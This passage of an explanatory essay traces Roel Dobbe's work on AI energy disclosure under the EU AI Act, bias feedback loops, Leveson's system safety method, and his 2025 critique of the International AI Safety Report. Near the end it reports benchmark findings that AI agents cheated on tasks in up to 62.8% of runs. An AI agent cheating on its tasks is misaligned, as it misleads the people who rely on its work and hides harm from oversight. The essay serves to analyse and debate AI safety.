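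The estimates for the whole sector had a similar weakness. Dobbe and Whittaker acknowledged that Belkhir and Elmeligi had estimated data centres' 2018 energy use from 2008 data, because nothing better was public. Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, found that data centres' electricity use rose only about 6% between 2010 and 2018 while their computing grew more than sixfold, because efficiency gains offset nearly all the growth.

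Others had made much worse forecasts. In 2017, a researcher at Huawei warned that internet-connected devices could use 20% of the world's electricity by 2025. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, criticised that warning.

The trend changed soon after the period that Masanet and colleagues studied. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their use has grown four times as fast as overall electricity use since 2017. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) takes these figures from the International Energy Agency, which expects data centres' consumption to double by 2030, largely because of AI.

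So Dobbe and Whittaker were wrong about data centres' recent past but largely right about the direction. The 14% figure still looks too high. If their consumption doubled, data centres would use less than 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, since other uses are growing too. The comparison is rough, because the 14% was a share of emissions and also counted networks and devices.

### Energy reporting in Europe

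In January 2021 the European Parliament's committees on AI and the environment held a joint hearing, bringing technology and climate policy together as the article's fifth recommendation had urged. The Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on Artificial Intelligence and the Green Deal* (2021) describes the hearing but does not name Dobbe as a speaker.

The hearing exposed a problem with the demand for disclosure. Dobbe and Whittaker had called computing actual energy use "easy", but Cathleen Berger, who managed sustainability at the software organisation Mozilla, told the committees that measuring the environmental footprint was incredibly complex, and that Mozilla had needed estimates for the energy used to run its products. They can both be right, because a data centre's owner can read a meter, but dividing the reading between thousands of customers and programs is much harder.

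The Socialists and Democrats, one of the European Parliament's largest groups, wanted high-risk AI to be authorised only after an environmental assessment. The AI Act of 2024 requires much less. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models' known or estimated energy consumption and give regulators this information on request, but need not publish it. Developers of high-risk systems must describe the computing resources they used. According to *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), the Act does not oblige them to monitor environmental impact, and only voluntary codes cover efforts to reduce it. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the technical standards meant to settle the details of energy documentation are not yet available.

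The largest gap concerns *inference*, the everyday running of a model after training. Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, found that the EU AI Act does not address reporting on the energy used for inference. This energy is often a significant part of a system's total consumption, according to *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026). The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection* adds that the Act leaves out water, minerals and electronic waste, which are much of what the full stack supply chain was meant to include.

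Separate European rules require data centres to report their use of energy, water and renewables, according to Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act*. These rules come closer to the disclosure AI Now wanted, but a customer cannot work out how much energy and water one model uses from figures for a whole building.

In a biographical note in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) writes that his results have informed "environmental assessments in the European AI Act". He gives no details, and the record of the 2021 hearing does not help confirm the claim, though he may have advised officials or legislators in other ways. The Act contains no compulsory environmental assessment, so any influence he had was probably on its documentation duties or voluntary codes.

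## From bias research to system safety

In his 2025 response, Dobbe argues that nobody can make AI safe by working on the model alone. Parts of that argument go back to 2018, when he was studying bias. The papers he wrote in between show which ideas he brought to AI Now and which he found later.

### Three kinds of bias

In 2018 most researchers on algorithmic fairness looked for bias in the data from which a program learns. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, thought this too narrow. They used a distinction that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, two researchers on values in technology, had drawn in 1996:

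- *Pre-existing bias* exists before anyone builds the system. A program that learns from a bank's past loan decisions will pick up any prejudice in them.
- *Technical bias* arises when designers turn something human into something a computer can process.
- *Emergent bias* appears only when people use the system.

Technical bias can enter at four points. Designers choose how to measure things, as Netflix did when it replaced ratings of one to five stars with a "like". They choose a model, which always leaves something out. They choose what the program should predict, and often have to accept a substitute, such as arrests in place of crimes. They also choose which errors to avoid. With a program that predicts reoffending, someone has to decide whether it is worse to keep harmless people in jail or to release dangerous ones.

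The main example of emergent bias was software that uses arrest records to decide where police should patrol. In a hypothetical case, two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. North has 60 arrests on record and South has 40, because police used to patrol North more. The department has ten patrols, and each makes five arrests a month wherever it goes. Every month the software sends eight patrols to the district with more arrests on record and two to the other, so North gains 40 arrests a month and South gains 10. After a year North has 540 arrests and South has 160, so North's share has risen from 60% to 77% even though the two districts have the same amount of crime.

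Correcting the original records would hardly help. If North had started with 51 arrests and South with 49, North's share after a year would still be 76%. The new records would also seem to confirm the software's forecasts, because most arrests really would happen in North. The department could break the loop by dividing each district's new arrests by the number of patrols it sent there, which would show that the districts are the same.

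Control engineers often face this problem when they model a machine from data they gather while the same model is controlling it, so their own actions affect what they measure. Dobbe and colleagues suggested that fairness researchers learn from how engineers handle this in aircraft and power grids. They also warned that social systems are harder to model because these systems change more slowly and are subject to outside economic forces.

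All four of the paper's authors gave Berkeley addresses in July 2018, and a Berkeley grant paid for the work, but AI Now had already influenced it. The authors quoted the institute's 2017 report on the need for interdisciplinary research and took two ideas from a talk Crawford gave in December 2017. One was that a system can harm people by representing them in demeaning ways, even if it denies them nothing. The other was "fairness forensics", which means keeping an open record of a system's biases. Because Dobbe was using AI Now's ideas while still at Berkeley, it is hard to separate the institute's influence from his own starting point.

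### Bias and security in the annual reports

The 2018 report's chapter on fairness deals mainly with statistical tests. One test requires a program to make errors equally often for each group, so that it turns down the same percentage of creditworthy Black and white applicants. Another requires defendants with the same risk score to reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. Except in special cases, a program cannot pass both. Removing sensitive information doesn't solve the problem either. In many places, women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that ignores gender tends to overstate women's risk.

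Whittaker and colleagues did not reject such tests, but feared that officials would treat a program that passed one as free of bias. They then turned to the paper by Dobbe and his Berkeley colleagues for a broader approach. They summarized it rather loosely, writing that bias "pre-exists the system itself" and then shows up in its data, design and use. The paper's main point was that design and use can create *new* bias, as in the policing example. Dobbe would probably have put this differently, so a colleague may have written or shortened the passage.

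In 2019 Crawford and colleagues discussed security flaws in machine learning and called for analysis to "expand beyond the algorithm". The endnotes to this passage include a paper by Dobbe, Thomas Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz. Elsewhere the report cites "Up Next for FAT\*", an article by Dobbe and Morgan Ames addressed to researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency. The passages closest to Dobbe's later position therefore rely partly on his work with Gilbert, Mintz and Ames, none of whom co-authored either annual report.

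### Hard choices

The security passage cited *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019). The paper's main case was the dispute over Amazon's facial recognition software, which had produced false matches with members of Congress in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union. Amazon replied that the test had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a serious task.

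According to Dobbe and colleagues, more testing could not have settled this because Amazon and the ACLU meant different things by safety. Amazon judged the software by its agreements with customers, who were supposed to choose the right settings, while the ACLU judged it by what could happen to members of the public, who were not party to those agreements. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a decision a *hard choice* when the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is simply better. Dobbe and colleagues argued that developers face many such choices and that the people affected should help make them.

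They proposed ways for people to object at every stage. During design, objectors could challenge what the system will measure, and "the option of not designing the system should remain viable". During training, the engineers would have to agree on what counts as adequate testing. After release, people would need both "exit", the ability to stop using the system, and "voice", a way to have their complaints considered. The proposal explains why people disagree about safety better than it explains how to settle their disagreements. Like AI Now's impact assessments, it leaves open who decides when objectors and builders cannot agree. The ability to stop using a system is also little help to someone whose face a camera scans in the street.

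Dobbe and his co-authors treated research on existential risk, the possibility that AI could do irreparable harm to civilisation, as complementary to research on fairness. They thought researchers in both fields were discovering that formulas could not capture human values. They mentioned "system safety" once, in passing, and did not cite Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose work became the basis of Dobbe's later position.

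Leveson appears in the revised version, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021), which came out after Dobbe had moved to Delft. The paper quotes a passage in which she and Joel Moses described safety as arising from the interactions among a system's parts. "Safety then becomes a control problem", they wrote, meaning that someone has to set limits on how the parts behave and enforce them. This view suited Dobbe, who was a control engineer.

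### Leveson's method

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. Leveson defines a *hazard* as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A car travelling too close to the one in front is in a hazardous state, even if no crash follows. Designers can control the distance between the cars, but not whether the driver in front brakes.

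An analysis starts with the losses that people want to prevent and works back to the hazards that could cause them. The analysts then turn each hazard into a *safety constraint*, a limit that the system must not cross, and decide whether software, a manager, a training rule, a law or some combination of these will enforce it. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk as people save time and money, so audits, accident investigations and reports from staff have to continue for as long as the system runs.

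A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, feedback about what is happening, and an adequate model of the process. Dobbe used these conditions to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. A system that assigned risk scores contributed to the scandal. The authorities had the power to act, but they used illegitimate data, had no safety constraint to prevent false accusations, and had no adequate model of what such accusations do to a family. Dobbe argued that a proper analysis would have led to safeguards such as a fair way to dispute the result.

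Arkansas's disabled residents needed the same safeguard, but got it only by going to court. Leveson's method could in principle provide it before anyone is harmed. The Dutch case doesn't prove that it would, because Dobbe already knew what had gone wrong. The method's results also depend on who lists the losses. An agency that wants to catch as much fraud as possible may list missed fraud but not false accusations. Dobbe acknowledged that the method can reinforce existing power, and wanted vulnerable people to help set the constraints. He has since studied machine learning in public agencies empirically, in a 2024 article with Delfos and others.

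Another of Leveson's lessons is that the working environment produces most of what investigators call human error. In 2016 a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither the driver nor the software had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. American investigators found that the car's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and that its software could not have identified a crossing lorry. Telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel would fix neither problem. Dobbe suggested restricting the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

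### The 2025 response

In January 2025, 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI and of technical ways to reduce them. Dobbe replied within about a week, objecting to two of its definitions. The experts defined a system as one or more models combined with other software, such as filters and user interfaces, but left out the people who use it. They defined safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe welcomed their discussion of system safety but noted that it was missing from their executive summary.

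Dobbe's main complaint was that the experts confused safety with *reliability*, which is how consistently a component does what it should.

A highly reliable system can still be unsafe, because it can harm people without any component failing. Facial recognition has become more accurate, and a government that wants to persecute a minority can use an accurate system more effectively than a poor one. This is a good example, though it stretches "safety" to cover oppression, which many people would call a violation of rights. Leveson's method allows this because analysts can include any loss that matters to them.

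High reliability is not necessary for safety either. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because crews update the forecasts with live measurements and train for sudden changes. This works because somebody can notice the error in time and knows what to do. The Arkansas assessor had no such opportunity, because nobody had anything to check the laptop's number against.

Dobbe also applied what Leveson calls the *curse of flexibility*. Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so programmers can keep adding features and patches until it is too complex for anyone to understand. Dobbe saw large generative models as the extreme case, because even their developers cannot fully explain how they work. Companies then build products on other companies' models, which separates the programmers from the people who know the hospital or benefits office where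 the product will run.

He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler, specialised software would often be a better choice where lives are at stake. His arguments support the weaker conclusion that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use. They don't show that every system containing one is unsafe, and his own aviation example shows how a well-designed system can tolerate an unreliable part. He was more careful in the text itself, where he answered "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe.

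### What Dobbe took from AI Now

The table compares the two annual reports with what Dobbe wrote in 2022 and 2025.

| Subject | AI Now reports | Dobbe's later work |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A fairness test that ignores the institution using the software is too limited | Claims about a model's safety mean nothing without its setting |
| Affected people | Communities should help assess systems and be able to reject them | Vulnerable people should help set the safety constraints |
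| Technical fixes | Passing a fairness test can create false confidence | Filters and further training may improve reliability but cannot establish safety |
| Climate | Companies should disclose AI's climate impact | Ever larger models add to environmental harm |
| Central value | Accountability and justice | Safety, as a route to other public values |
| Main method | Regulation, impact assessments, lawsuits and organising | Hazard analysis and continuous control |
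| After an accident | Establish who is responsible and liable | Find out how the whole system allowed it, and avoid blame |

Dobbe's earlier training explains much of the first three rows just as well as AI Now's influence does. A control engineer learns to study a machine together with its surroundings. The 2018 bias paper already criticised purely technical solutions and asked designers to involve the people affected.

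AI Now's influence is clearer in what Dobbe wrote about power. In 2022 he cited the institute's 2018 report when discussing exaggerated marketing and accountability gaps, and its 2019 report when discussing risks to democratic institutions. He also drew on several people who had signed the annual reports. He cited Richardson on biased police data, Amba Kak and Ben Green on the weakness of human oversight, and Whittaker on large technology companies' control over AI infrastructure. In a 2020 paper, he and Deborah Raji, another signatory of the 2019 report, had argued that technical components alone cannot explain AI accidents. His training as a control engineer did not cover these subjects, and they give his version of system safety a stronger focus on who controls the technology.

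Dobbe took the hazard analysis from Leveson. His years at AI Now may have prepared him for it, since the 2018 report recommended aviation and road safety agencies as models for regulating AI. But the 2019 version of *Hard Choices*, which he published late in his time there, shows no sign of her work.

Dobbe came to treat blame differently from the annual reports. Whittaker and colleagues had asked "who is responsible when AI systems harm us?" and wanted companies to face consequences. Leveson's seventh lesson is that "blame is the enemy of safety", because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Dobbe warned that accountability gaps could lead to finger-pointing that distracts from the causes of an accident. He still wanted accountability, and recommended agreeing in advance on who will judge a mistake and how to appeal. This approach has worked in aviation, which has strong regulators.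 An AI company without a strong regulator could use the same language to avoid consequences for the harm it causes.

### How much the model matters

Recent tests of AI agents challenge Dobbe's position. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan (December 2026), reported how often different models cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If an agency gave each model 1,000 similar tasks, its staff could investigate the 8 or so cases of cheating expected from GPT-6.2 Astra but would struggle with the roughly 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

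By Dobbe's distinction, how often a model cheats is a matter of reliability, while the harm depends on what the agent can reach and whether anyone checks its work. A single undetected case in a payment system could do more damage than hundreds that a reviewer catches. The choice of model is still important, because if the rates differed that much, it could be one of the most effective safety measures open to the agency.

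In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take a more moderate position. They cite Dobbe's response with approval and agree that many technical approaches confuse safety with better performance. But they call properties such as robustness and good results on bias tests "necessary for responsible design", though not enough on their own to establish safety. One of their examples supports paying attention to the model itself. American developers built a program to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used past healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Black patients spend far less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The inequality came from society, but the developers could have reduced the harm by choosing a better measure.

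Another example from Kroll and colleagues supports Dobbe's view that organisation matters. They write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities when it added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner. The company told regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, but Boeing did not tell the pilots. After fatal crashes, the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. More tests on the tanker would not have helped, because the danger came from how the subsystem worked in a different aircraft, with crews who did not know about the differences.
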